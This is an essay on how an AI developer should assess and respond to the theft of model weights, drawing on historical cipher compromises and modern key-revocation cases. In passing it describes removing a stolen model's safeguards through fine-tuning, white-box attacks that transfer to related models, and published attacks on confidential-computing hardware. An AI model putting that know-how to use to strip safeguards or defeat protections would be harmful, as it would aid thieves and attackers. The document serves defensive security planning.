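The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, after his former wife reported him. A month later Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, said the navy had the problem "bounded". In July a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Smith thinks the Soviets could have read far more than that.

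It is uncertain how many messages the Soviets read. Yurchenko said that thousands of people worked on the material, but in 1994 a Russian source who claimed to have run the effort said he'd had only 25 people and a low daily output, according to the ISCAP history, which adds that nobody has confirmed the figure of a million. The navy had to assume that the Soviets had read everything they could, so it could decide which keys and plans to replace without knowing the true figure. It would have needed that figure to judge whether Walker had caused any particular operation to fail. Oleg Kalugin, one of Walker's KGB managers, maintained that North Vietnam had benefited from his material, but Boris Solomatin, who recruited Walker, said the KGB had passed on very little, to avoid exposing him.

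The navy had few records to narrow the list. Laura Heath, a US Army major, studied the fleet broadcast, the system that carried all operational orders to ships at sea. She found that far too many people had access to the keys, and that the navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying "even in theory", according to her thesis abstract, which *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reprints. An audit could show that every key list was in its safe or properly destroyed, but not whether someone had photographed it first. Schneier calls her work a doctoral thesis from 2001, but Whitecaps' *Masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005) identifies it as a master's thesis from June 2005, a date that fits better with Schneier's recollection of blogging about it that year.

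Investigators therefore depended heavily on Walker, who agreed to describe his spying as part of a plea bargain. He claimed that he supplied KW-7 keys only for random future dates. Few commentators believe this, and it conflicts with NSA's view that he mainly sold keys that had already been used. He also repeatedly denied selling keys for voice radios used in Vietnam, then admitted it. Investigators can reasonably add items to the list of what a thief gained because he admits to them, but his denials are a poor reason to remove any.

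Much of what the Soviets deciphered was probably months old and of little use in battle. Smith believes the worst damage was that the Soviet navy learned where its ships and methods were inferior, and which direction American weapons development was taking. Solomatin said that Walker's material had helped the KGB understand "how your military actually thinks". Such knowledge is hard to list, and the US Navy could not undo the loss by changing keys.

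### Telegrams that the Soviet Union could not take back

The Soviet Union had a similar problem with its own messages. The US Army had been collecting Soviet diplomatic telegrams since 1939, and on 1 February 1943 it began a programme, later called Venona, to study them. Some of the telegrams were reports from KGB officers, according to NSA's *Venona Story*. Their clerks turned the reports into numbers with a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad, whose pages only the sender and receiver held. Nobody can break such a cipher if the clerks use each page only once, but the factory that printed the pads had apparently issued some pages twice.

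If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are code numbers from two telegrams, and the clerks added the same random number *k* to both, then a codebreaker can subtract one enciphered number from the other:

(*g*₁ + *k*) − (*g*₂ + *k*) = *g*₁ − *g*₂

The random number cancels out, leaving a result that depends only on the codebook. The codebreakers still took years to reconstruct the codebook. They eventually read 49% of the KGB's 1944 telegrams from New York to Moscow, 15% of those from 1943, and only 1.8% of those from 1942, when there were few duplicate pages.

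The KGB found out about the programme early. One of its agents, Bill Weisband, worked in the Russian section at Arlington Hall from 1945, and another, the British intelligence officer Kim Philby, received summaries of the translations between 1949 and 1951. The Soviet Union could then warn its agents and take more care with new pads, but it "could not, at any rate, get the messages back", as NSA puts it. In 1949 the decrypted telegrams, some of them nearly five years old, exposed Klaus Fuchs, who had given the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets. The work went on until 1980 and produced about 3,000 translations.

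### How one website exposed hundreds

In the Pueblo and Walker cases, the damage spread because many ships used the same keys. A later loss at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) spread because the websites it used to communicate with informants in several countries shared a design. The sites hid a messaging system behind ordinary-looking pages. Iran found them between 2009 and 2013 by searching with Google, according to Axios' *Iran compromised Obama-era CIA communications using Google* (2018).

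Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022) describes how such a search could work. The researchers, based at the University of Toronto, started with one known site and used old internet scans and archived pages to find 885 sites that they attributed to the CIA with high confidence. The sites contained similar code. According to the Washington Examiner's *CIA websites’ shortcomings resulted in dozens of deaths, research finds*, the CIA had also put some of them at consecutive internet addresses registered to apparently fictitious companies. The researchers thought a motivated amateur could have mapped the network while it was running.

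Suppose that each of 885 sites has a 0.1% chance of discovery in a year. If the sites have nothing in common, the CIA should expect to lose about one of them. If finding one site reveals all the others, the chance of losing the whole network is

1 − 0.999⁸⁸⁵ ≈ 59%

In 2013 hundreds of CIA officers worked to contain the damage, many without a break for weeks (Dorfman and McLaughlin, 2018, *The CIA's communications suffered a catastrophic compromise. It started in Iran*). Some took down or rebuilt the websites, and others got informants to safety. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Brief* (2018) cites Dorfman and McLaughlin's finding that the failure potentially compromised "close to 70 percent of operations". Like the Pueblo assessors' first list, that figure was presumably an estimate of what an enemy could have discovered, rather than a count of operations it had discovered.

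More than two dozen of the CIA's sources in China reportedly died in 2011 and 2012. It is unclear how many of these deaths resulted from the websites, because an alleged double agent may have led the Chinese to the system. John Reidy, a contractor, had reported the weakness years earlier, but the CIA had not acted.

### What a copy of the weights gives the thief

A developer's inventory should begin with the files on every machine the intruder controlled, including older versions of the model and versions adapted for particular customers. The developer can rule out the theft of a model if complete network records show that too little data left the network to contain it, even in compressed form. At sixteenfold compression, the 3.6-terabyte example model that Brown and colleagues used would fit into 225 gigabytes, so the developer could not rule out its theft if 500 gigabytes had left the network.

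**Use of the model.** The weights of that example model need 19 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. With fourfold compression, they need only five, so a single eight-chip server can hold them, although serving many users at once takes more memory. At RAND's upper estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, a million dollars pays for 200 billion tokens. The thief needs engineers who can run large models, but anyone who hosts downloadable models employs such people. The thief can also read the model's full chain of thought, which a distiller can only try to extract.

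A thief can remove a model's safeguards by training it further on examples of it complying with requests it would normally refuse. The computing needed is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so if a million tokens of examples are enough, the job takes about a ten-millionth of the computing needed to train the same model on ten trillion tokens. The work requires someone who has adapted models before, but the methods are public.

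Language models can repeat some passages of their training text word for word, including any private data in them. Someone who holds the weights can send millions of prompts in search of such passages, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. This takes little skill, but the thief may not be able to tell a real telephone number from one the model made up. The risk is greatest for a model trained on customers' conversations or a company's internal documents.

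Stolen weights give the thief some clues to how the model was trained. They show how many layers it has and how its parts connect, but reveal much less about which data the developer chose, in what order the model learned it, and which experiments failed. The RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) confirms that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Studying the weights takes few chips but needs expert researchers, and the thief must then pay for a training run to use what they learn.

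**Attacks on related models.** A thief who has the weights can develop white-box attacks, which use the model's internal calculations to find inputs that defeat its safeguards. Developers often build several products on one base model, so an attack on the stolen model may also work on related ones, much as a flaw in one CIA website exposed the others. Finding these attacks requires specialists and repeated runs of the model, but far less computing than training a model. The developer has to consider whether the attacks would work on each related model it still has in service.

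The developer has one great advantage over the navy, because it has an identical copy of what the thief took. It can remove the safeguards from that copy, measure how much the model helps with dangerous tasks, and search it for private data. From these tests the developer can learn what a thief could do, but not what this thief has done or intends to do. The tests can also underestimate the danger, since the thief still has the stolen copy and may later find a better technique to use on it.

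### The value of stolen training methods

An intruder who reaches the weights may also have read the developer's code and research notes, which reveal far more about its training methods than the weights do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. They warn that a thief who learns these methods could gain years of progress, and that methods can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

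One can use their rate to put a rough price on a stolen method. If a rival is one year behind in its methods and would otherwise spend $200 million on a training run, catching up would cut the bill to

$200 million ÷ 2^(12/8) ≈ $71 million

With a two-year gap, the cost falls to $25 million. The saving applies to later runs too, until the rival would have discovered or read about the methods anyway. These are upper estimates, because stolen notes are seldom complete and a rival may need months to make another company's methods work on its own chips and data. A rival with few chips saves less money than one about to spend billions.

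### Cover time

In cryptography, cover time is how long a secret must be kept before its exposure stops mattering. It can vary greatly among one government's messages. The Pueblo's tactical codes had to protect an order for hours at most, while a KGB telegram that pointed to a spy was still dangerous years later.

A theft of weights gives the thief an advantage only until the thief could have had an equal model anyway. That could happen when someone publishes one, or when the thief can afford to train one. If the theft occurs *a* months after the developer finishes the model, and the thief takes *s* months to get it running, the advantage lasts for

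min(*L*, *H* × log₂(*C*/*B*)) − *a* − *s*

months. Here *L* is the lag between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones, *H* is the time in which the computing needed for a given performance halves, *C* is what the developer spent on training, and *B* is what the thief could spend. The logarithm counts how many halvings it takes to bring the cost within the thief's budget.

The example sets *L* at 12 months because Bengio and colleagues put the lag at under a year. It sets *H* at eight months, the figure from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and *C* at $200 million, close to RAND's figure for Gemini Ultra. It assumes that the thief steals the model three months after its completion and needs one more month to get it running. The eight-month figure covers a period that ended in 2023, so the last column shows the result if the computing needed were now falling sixfold a year.

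| Thief's training budget | When the thief could have had an equal model | Advantage from the theft | Advantage with a sixfold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Month 12, by downloading one | 8 months | 8 months |
| $50 million | Month 12, by downloading one | 8 months | 5 months |
| $100 million | Month 8, by training one | 4 months | Under 1 month |

Stealing a model's weights saves the richest thief the least time, because it was already the closest to having a comparable model. It may still do the most harm, since it can run many more copies than other thieves could during the months it gains.

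The calculation leaves out some things that would shorten the thief's advantage, such as cheaper chips and the lower cost of training on a stolen model's answers. It also leaves out things that would lengthen it. Better methods reduce the thief's costs only if the thief learns of them, so a leading developer that keeps its methods secret slows its rivals' training. Companies that now publish their weights might stop. The lag between closed and downloadable models is an estimate based on prominent benchmarks, and a downloadable model could match the stolen one on those but still be well behind it at the one task the thief cares about, such as finding flaws in software.

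The result also applies only to the use of the model. A stolen password stops mattering when its owner changes it, but a medical record that the model has memorised may be sensitive for the rest of the patient's life. Anything the thief makes with the model during those eight months, such as a working cyberattack or a successor trained on its answers, also lasts after they end. The assessment should therefore give each item on the list its own cover time.

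These dates can help a developer choose countermeasures. If the theft gives the thief eight months' use of a leading model, a measure that takes a year to put in place will come too late to limit that use.

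## How quickly compromised keys were replaced

The usual remedy for a stolen key is to replace it. During the Second World War, the British and American navies kept one broken cipher in service for about sixteen months while German U-boats used it to find convoys. The delay came partly from doubt about whether the Germans had broken the cipher, and partly from the work of printing new books and getting them to hundreds of ships.

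### The steps in a key change

Commander W. G. S. Tighe examined the Royal Navy's wartime record in the Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945). His examples show what can go wrong at each step of a replacement.

1. Headquarters fixes the cryptoperiod in advance, so that keys change on a known date even if nobody suspects a loss. By June 1941 most of the navy's cipher tables changed twice a month.
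2. It prints the next edition and sends it out before anyone needs it. When war began in September 1939, the navy had no spare table for the code its small vessels used, so a table from February 1937 stayed in force until November.
3. It orders the change, either on schedule or early if it suspects a loss.
4. Users confirm that they have the new edition. Some ships still lacked a new naval code when it came into force on 20 August 1940, and until early September the Admiralty had to send its general messages in another system.
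5. Users destroy the old edition. An expired key still opens any messages the enemy recorded, which is why the Soviet Union paid John Walker for used ones.

### The exposure formula

If a thief starts using a stolen key at once, he can read new messages for

exposure = time to detect + time to decide + time to distribute

The time to detect runs from the theft until the owner has good reason to suspect it. The time to decide runs from then until somebody orders a change, and the time to distribute runs from that order until the last user has made the change.

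Changing keys on a schedule limits the exposure even if the owner never notices the theft. If keys change monthly and the theft happens on a random day, the thief has about 15 days on average before the next change. Storing future keys in advance weakens this protection, because a thief who opens the safe will probably find next month's keys beside this month's. If a ship carries keys for two further months, the stolen keys would cover about 75 days on average. If the owner then takes 60 days to detect the theft, five to decide to replace the keys and five to distribute new ones, the thief could read messages until the emergency change on day 70.

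Headquarters can't use reserve tables stolen from a ship for an emergency change, so it needs an edition the ship did not carry, such as one stored at naval bases. The Royal Navy had this problem in June 1941, when it lost several unused tables and had to keep some current ones in force for longer than planned.

### Smaller compartments

The number of messages a theft exposes is roughly

messages per day × share of traffic on the stolen key × days of exposure

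If a navy sends 1,000 messages a day on one worldwide key, and a stolen key stays in use for 70 days, the theft exposes 70,000 messages. If ten regions with equal traffic have separate keys, a theft in one region exposes 7,000. But headquarters then has to print and deliver ten editions of the key instead of one.

The Royal Navy adopted regional tables after losing the destroyer HMS Hardy at Narvik in April 1940. Hardy carried a full set of codes and ciphers. The navy had to assume that the Germans had them all, which disrupted its communications for a long time. That autumn it began issuing separate tables for three areas of the world. It also gave ships entering dangerous waters a special table to carry instead of the normal ones. Ships elsewhere often held both a regional and a worldwide table, so an enemy who boarded such a ship could still get both.

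After the war, the British found that the Germans had apparently recovered nothing from Hardy, but the false alarm had led to a useful change. Japan's navy made a similar change in August 1942, when it gave separate groups of users their own codebooks or cipher tables within its main system, which the Americans called JN-25. According to Sinclair's *JN-25 fact sheet* (2004), this made the American codebreakers' work harder and more tedious.

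### The convoy cipher

British, Canadian and American ships used a codebook called Naval Cypher No. 3 to coordinate Atlantic convoys. Clerks disguised its code numbers with a table of 15,000 random numbers, starting at a different place in the table for each message. The Allies changed the table often but kept the same codebook from June 1941 to June 1943.

A codebreaker can cancel out the random numbers when several messages use the same stretch of a table, as with the Soviet telegrams. The number of overlapping messages is called the depth. According to a US Navy history, *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, once the Germans had the codebook, they could usually read part of a message at a depth of three, and sometimes at two. The history suggests they had obtained copies of the book, but the Admiralty, which had questioned German codebreakers,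 believed they had reconstructed it from intercepted messages.

By mid-February 1942 German codebreakers were making rapid progress. At their best they read about 80% of the messages they intercepted, and in early 1943 they sometimes learned of a convoy's movements ten to twenty hours in advance. They had read 16 signals about convoys HX 229 and SC 122, including some in other codes, before U-boats attacked the convoys that March and sank 22 ships.

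Changing the tables faster could not solve the problem. In mid-1942 another British naval code of the same type carried 575,000 number groups a month on its general table. The navy changed this table four times a month, the fastest rate it ever managed for such tables. On average, each number in the table was therefore in use

575,000 ÷ (4 × 15,000) ≈ 10 times

The navy would have needed about 19 editions a month to bring the average down to two. Even then, clerks would have overused some parts of the table, because they kept choosing starting points on the first few pages despite repeated warnings.

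A new codebook gave better protection. The US Navy history estimates that the Germans needed five to seven months to make good progress against one. If a codebook is in force for *P* months and the enemy needs *r* months to reconstruct it, the enemy can read it for about *P* − *r* months. By this estimate, a codebook replaced every six months would be readable for at most a month. Naval Cypher No. 3 was in force for 24 months, which gives 17 to 19 months of reading, close to the actual figure of about 16. After the war, the Admiralty recommended replacing codebooks at least every six months.

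### From suspicion to proof

On 18 February 1943 the German navy rearranged three groups of U-boats within half an hour to intercept convoy ON 166, which had just received orders to change course. American codebreakers were reading some of the U-boats' Enigma messages and suspected that the Germans had read the convoy's orders. They warned the headquarters of Admiral King, the head of the US Navy, on 26 February, but they could not check this because they did not receive copies of the orders sent to convoys.

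They got their proof in May, according to *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another part of the US Navy history. Three German messages had an extra layer of encipherment, which the codebreakers solved by guessing that the messages contained the German for "an expected convoy". One message gave the position of convoy HX 237 at a particular time on 6 May. The codebreakers then gained access to the convoy files and found that an escort had reported the convoy's position for the same time in Naval Cypher No. 3. The two positions were less than two nautical miles apart, a difference small enough to come from the Germans giving positions as grid squares.

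The British may have known much earlier. Joseph's *Revealed* quotes the historian Ralph Erskine as saying they found out in August 1942. This fits with HyperWar's *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, a British list in which the first German reference to a message in Naval Cypher No. 3 dates from 29 July. However, the British compiled the list in June 1943, so it does not show when they recognised each case. In the six cases involving this cipher, the information appeared in enemy hands 2 to 20 days after the Allies sent it. These delays could have made the leak seem less dangerous than it was.

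The Allies repeated some of the mistakes the Germans had made with Enigma. The people reading German messages didn't have the Allied messages they needed to compare them with, and according to the US Navy history, it is doubtful that anyone had a complete set. According to Joseph, Bletchley Park assigned only two people to the security of British naval ciphers, and one of them was the head of Bletchley Park, who had little time for it.

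Poor information also led the Royal Navy to abandon a measure that was working. In January 1941 it began to disguise the numbers that told the receiver where in the table to start. The Germans read nothing in the main naval cipher for about four weeks, and afterwards barely a tenth of what they had read before. That September the navy switched to a procedure it thought was better, and the Germans regained most of their earlier success. The navy did not bring the disguise back until December 1942.

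### Why the new books took so long

Erskine blames logistics, poor organisation and divided responsibility for the slow replacement of Naval Cypher No. 3. He points out that replacing it was only a printing job, and "compared to the cost of a ship that's buttons." But the navy needed to have started printing months earlier. The Admiralty had made No. 3, the joint cipher, from an edition meant for its own ships, so it had to keep its previous codebook in service longer. By April 1943 it considered a new joint book much overdue but had no spare edition to issue.

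The next book, Naval Cypher No. 5, was due to take effect for British ships on 1 June 1943, and the British and US navies agreed to use it for convoys too. In the meantime the British replaced the most heavily used code groups, those for positions and compass bearings. In May they asked the US Navy to put standard British ciphers on its convoy escorts, but it refused. The Allies withdrew Naval Cypher No. 3 on 10 June.

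The US Navy history attributes the change to the proof that Navy codebreakers had found in May. That can be only part of the explanation, since the British could hardly have printed a new codebook and delivered it to both navies in a month. The proof may have prevented a delay, but the date of the change depended mainly on work begun earlier.

The two accounts also disagree about whether the new cipher was secure. The US Navy history says that the Germans read Naval Cypher No. 5 in October and November 1943, citing as evidence that U-boats received the planned positions of two convoys. The Admiralty found that the Germans had no success with the cipher. The Admiralty is probably right, because the leaked positions were rendezvous points or routes for ships that had fallen behind, and the navies also broadcast these positions in a merchant code that the Germans could read. For the November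 convoy, the Germans seem to have known the stragglers' route but not the convoy's own. Even after a compromised cipher is replaced, information can still leak if it is also sent in another cipher that the enemy can read.

### Black Friday

After the war, American codebreakers read messages from the Soviet armed forces, police and industry. During 1948 they lost access to one system after another until they could read none of them. They called the disaster "Black Friday", although the losses took several months and *The Korean War* (2005) notes that none of the changes came at the end of a week.

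Moscow had learned about the American successes from an insider. NSA's *Days of Bourbon* concludes that the source was probably William Weisband, the Soviet agent at Arlington Hall. CrimeReads suggests that Kim Philby may also have warned Moscow, but he began receiving summaries of the American work only in 1949, after the changes.

An agent like Weisband can greatly shorten the time it takes to detect a compromise and decide what to do about it. He could tell Moscow which systems the Americans were reading, so nobody had to infer it from the enemy's movements or rule out other explanations such as radar. But he had worked in the Russian section since 1945, so either he or his handlers took a long time to pass on the warning, or Moscow took a long time to act on it. The Soviet Union also moved much of its military traffic from radio to landlines, which protected it even where a new cipher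 might have been weak.

### The codebooks on the I-1

On the night of 29 January 1943, two New Zealand warships drove the Japanese submarine I-1 onto a reef off Guadalcanal. The crew took the current codebooks ashore. Pacific Wrecks says the crew destroyed these books, but Bradsher (2017), in *The Sinking of the Japanese Submarine I-1 off of Guadalcanal*, finds that accounts differ over whether the senior surviving officer burned or buried them. The crew left other books on board, including reserve codes for future months.

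Japan knew about the loss of the submarine by the next morning and spent over two weeks trying to destroy the wreck:

- On 2 February a party of 19 men returned with depth charges and explosives. The blast was too weak to destroy it.
- On 10 February eight dive-bombers with 42 fighters attacked it, and one bomb hit near the conning tower.
- On 13 February another submarine, the I-2, searched for the wreck in the dark and could not find it. American patrol boats drove it off two nights later.
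- On 17 February a torpedo, apparently from the I-2, passed close to two American divers.

These efforts helped show the Americans that the wreck was valuable. Admiral Halsey, the American commander in the area, wrote on 13 February that the Japanese seemed worried about secret publications on board. His divers had recovered the first codebooks that day. Staff at a radio station on Guadalcanal dried the books on top of a receiver and sent them to the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor.

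Japan changed its codes after the loss, but it could not simply switch to the reserve codes in the wreck, because the Americans might already have them. By April the changes had made the codebreakers' work harder, but they still read a message giving the itinerary of Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of the Japanese fleet, and American fighters shot down his aircraft on 18 April. It is unclear how much the I-1 books contributed.

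Slow distribution had hurt Japan before. Sinclair reports that a new JN-25 codebook, dated July 1941, was due to take effect around 1 May 1942 but did not do so until 28 May. During those four weeks, American codebreakers learned much of the plan for the attack on Midway, which began a week after the change. A change on time would have hindered them badly, because NSA notes that each new codebook or table sent them back almost to the beginning.

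### Heartbleed and Storm-0558

Owners can now send out a new key in seconds, but someone still has to decide to use it. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites used to encrypt connections. With each request, an attacker could read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory, which might contain the private key the site used to prove its identity. Theft usually left no trace, so every owner of an affected site had to assume that the key was compromised. Owners had to fix the software, create a new key, obtain a certificate for it and revoke the old certificate.

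*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes, Levin et al., 2014) tracked the certificates of the million most popular websites. Three weeks after the Heartbleed bug was announced, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates still needed reissuing and over 87% still needed revoking. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that the process depended on staff being at work. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that 14% of the sites that replaced their certificates kept the same private key, so the replacement gave them no protection.

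Microsoft had far fewer people to persuade in 2023, when a China-based espionage group it calls Storm-0558 obtained one of its signing keys. The group used the key to forge tokens showing that a user had logged in, then used them to read email at 22 organisations. The US State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes on 15 June, a month after the first known use of the forged tokens, and told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) says the company blocked tokens signed with the key in its web mail service on 27 June and finished replacing the key on 29 June. Microsoft ran the servers that checked the tokens, so it could act within days of understanding the attack.

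The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group used a key from 2016 that Microsoft had intended to retire in March 2021. Microsoft had been replacing such keys by hand but stopped that year after a replacement caused a major outage, so the old key still worked. The key was also supposed to be confined to one compartment, personal accounts, but a flaw let the group use it to open the mail of companies and governments.

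The table compares the cases by the three terms of the exposure formula.

| Case | Detect | Decide | Distribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Cypher No. 3 | About 6 months by Erskine's account, 15 by the US Navy's | Up to 9 months | About 1 month after the proof, with the new book already in preparation |
| Soviet systems, 1948 | Up to 3 years after Weisband joined the Russian section | Unknown | Several months |
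| I-1 codebooks | Overnight | Unknown | Some changes in force by April |
| Heartbleed | About 2 years from the faulty software's release | Left to each website's owner | Under 27% of certificates reissued after 3 weeks |
| Storm-0558 | 1 month from the first known use | 11 days, including the investigation | 2 days to finish replacing the key |

Most of these owners would have gained little from a faster way of delivering keys. A spare codebook would have helped the Royal Navy more in 1942, and Microsoft would have gained more by keeping to its own schedule for replacing keys.

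### Replacing the algorithm

New keys do not help if the cipher itself is weak. The users then need a new cipher, which usually means new equipment or software at both ends of every connection. The Allies made such a change after their trouble with the convoy cipher. In October 1942 the US Navy demonstrated a prototype adaptor in London. It let British cipher machines exchange messages with American ones. The combined system came into service in the North Atlantic nearly 13 months later, on 1 November 1943, with about 250 British and Canadian ships equipped. The navies still had to fit the machines to ships elsewhere. The Admiralty found no evidence that the Germans ever broke the combined system.

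A much larger replacement is now under way. Organisations had already begun moving to newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, which could break some of the cryptography in use today. They got another reason to hurry on 5 December 2026, when *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* was published. The companies announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government before the announcement, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards, which both companies plan to adopt in the first half of 2027.

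The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. It too saw no immediate threat.

The defenders have two advantages that the Royal Navy lacked in 1942. They learned of the weaknesses from their own side's research rather than from an enemy, although another country may have found them too. They also have a replacement ready, because the US standards agency NIST published the first of the new standards in August 2024. Distribution will probably take the longest, because each organisation has to find every program and device that uses an affected algorithm, and many depend on suppliers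 to update them. The companies are keeping the details secret, which makes it harder for attackers to exploit the weaknesses but also harder for other organisations to know which systems to change first.

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether such a change will come in time. Let *x* be a message's cover time in years, *y* the years needed to replace the algorithm, and *z* the years until an enemy can break it. The owner has a problem if

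*x* + *y* > *z*

because the enemy can record messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose that a developer sends model weights between data centres under an affected algorithm, needs six months to replace it, and has an enemy who will be able to break it in three years. If the weights lose most of their value to a thief within a year, the sum is 1.5 and the developer has time. If the same connection carries medical records that must stay secret for 50 years, the developer is already too late for any that the enemy has recorded.

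## What can be revoked or replaced after a model is stolen

A key change works because the people who receive it cooperate. When the Admiralty withdrew a cipher table, its own clerks stopped using it, so the Germans could not use their copy to read new messages. Similarly, when an AI developer revokes a stolen item, the revocation works only if whoever receives the item checks it before accepting it and follows the instruction to reject it.

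| Stolen item | Who has to refuse it | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Staff password or access token | The developer's servers | Files already copied with it |
| Customer's token | The developer's servers | Answers already collected |
| Key for signing login tokens | Every server that checks logins | Data already read |
| Key for signing software | Every customer's computer | Altered programs already installed |
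| Encrypted weights | Whoever holds the decryption key | A file that the old key would still open |
| Readable weights | Only the thief could | A working model |

Signing keys take longer to revoke than passwords because revoking a key also affects the genuine items signed with it. A developer that signs its programs so customers can recognise them must sign them all again with a new key. It must also get customers to stop trusting the old key, and the slow response to Heartbleed suggests that many would take weeks.

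Kerckhoffs's principle requires a cipher to have a part that can be changed. Engineers have tried to give model weights such a part by encrypting them, dividing them among several holders, or making the network depend on a secret. These measures can help only if the developer takes them before the theft.

### Encrypted weights on approved machines

Ordinary encryption protects only stored weights, but some processors and AI chips can now also protect data while they work on it, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Before releasing the decryption key to such a machine, a developer can demand attestation, which is cryptographic proof that the machine is running approved hardware and software. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes how one system does this on machines that belong to strangers:

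1. The machine starts in a protected mode.
2. Its AI chips produce a signed report showing that they are genuine Nvidia hardware with memory protection switched on.
3. The main processor includes that report in its own signed report, along with a measurement of the software it has loaded.
4. A key service compares the measurement with the expected value and checks the signatures. It releases the key to the machine's encrypted disk only if everything matches.

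If any check fails, the system marks the machine as offline.

A thief who copies the encrypted file must also steal the key, deceive the key service or read the weights out of an approved machine. If only the file was stolen, the developer should encrypt its own copies under a new key and destroy every copy of the old key, because the old key will always open the stolen file, just as an old cipher key will always decrypt recorded messages. If an approved machine has leaked the readable weights, changing the key can't help, but investigators could still use the key service's log to find which machines had received the key and focus on those.

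Running a model with confidential computing is now only slightly slower than running it without, if the system is configured well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with the protection on and off. A well-configured system lost 1 to 3% of its speed, with a loss of about 1.5% for a model with 229 billion weights on four GPUs. Poorly configured systems lost 30 to 40%.

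Most of that difference came from how the software sent instructions. Each instruction to an AI chip took about 12 microseconds longer because the system had to encrypt it. In a test program that sent about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled the instructions, protection made each step only 4% longer.

Training on eight chips was 10 to 13% slower because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data. On a $200 million training run, that would add roughly $20 million to $26 million. Larger clusters might slow down more, but Asad and Grunseid did not test traffic between machines. They also did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its own attestation layer did not slow down a protected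 model with 8 billion weights once the model was running.

### When the hardware itself needs revoking

Approved hardware can turn out to have flaws. In 2025 Google and Intel reviewed TDX, Intel's technology for protected machines. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that let whoever controlled the host computer take full control of a protected machine, and four that could leak confidential memory from Intel's own security software. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers.

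Intel gives each security component a version number. After a serious flaw, it can carry out a "TCB recovery", named for the trusted computing base, the set of components that everything else relies on. Attestation reports then mark machines still running the old version as less secure, and a key service can refuse them. This resembles withdrawing an edition of a codebook, and it also creates work for honest users. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proposal for certifying secret programs without disclosing them, explains that certificates issued under the old version stop working, so the owner has to repeat the computation behind each one on an updated machine.

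Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a flaw that updates do not repair. AMD's processors sign attestation reports with a key that depends on the version of their internal software. In simplified form, the key for version *v* comes from

*k*ᵥ = *H*^(255−*v*)(*s*)

where *s* is a secret built into the chip and *H* is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The exponent is the number of times the chip applies *H*. Someone who takes over an old version can apply *H* again to get the keys for still older versions, but cannot work backwards to a newer one.

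Shen and Qin extracted *s* itself from an AMD Milan processor, using only software. Anyone who has *s* can calculate the key for every version, so an outdated or hostile machine can produce a report that it is fully up to date. The attack requires full control of the host computer, and Shen and Qin showed it only on Milan. But a developer using those chips would have to stop releasing keys to Milan machines and move the work to other hardware, because installing the next update would not restore trust.

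Encryption protects weights much better against a remote intruder than against someone with physical access to the machine, such as a data centre technician or a government that can order entry to the building. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledges that researchers defeated the encryption of a running server by attaching a device to its memory. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, built the device for under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines and used them to pass Nvidia's checks while running AI work outside the protected area. AMD plans no fix because its protection does not cover physical attacks, which Intel (2025) also considers out of scope.

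### Weights split among custodians

A developer can divide a decryption key so that no one person can use it alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key into shares so that a chosen number of shares is enough to recover the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The developer chooses a random slope, say 3, and gives the custodians the values of 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16, one each. Any two of these points determine the line, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key, 7. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

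The custodians can later change their shares without changing the key. If they switch to the line 7 + 8*x*, the new shares are 15, 23 and 31. A thief who stole the first custodian's 10 last year and steals the second custodian's 23 today will draw a line that gives −3 at *x* = 0, which is the wrong key. Changing the shares therefore makes a single stolen share useless, and the weights can stay as they are. The custodians must delete their old shares, since any two of those still give the key.

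Relying on custodians to unlock the weights does not reduce the model's accuracy and adds only a short delay each time. It works well for backups, but it does not protect a running model, because the machines running it need the readable weights. Two custodians can also conspire to unlock the weights without permission.

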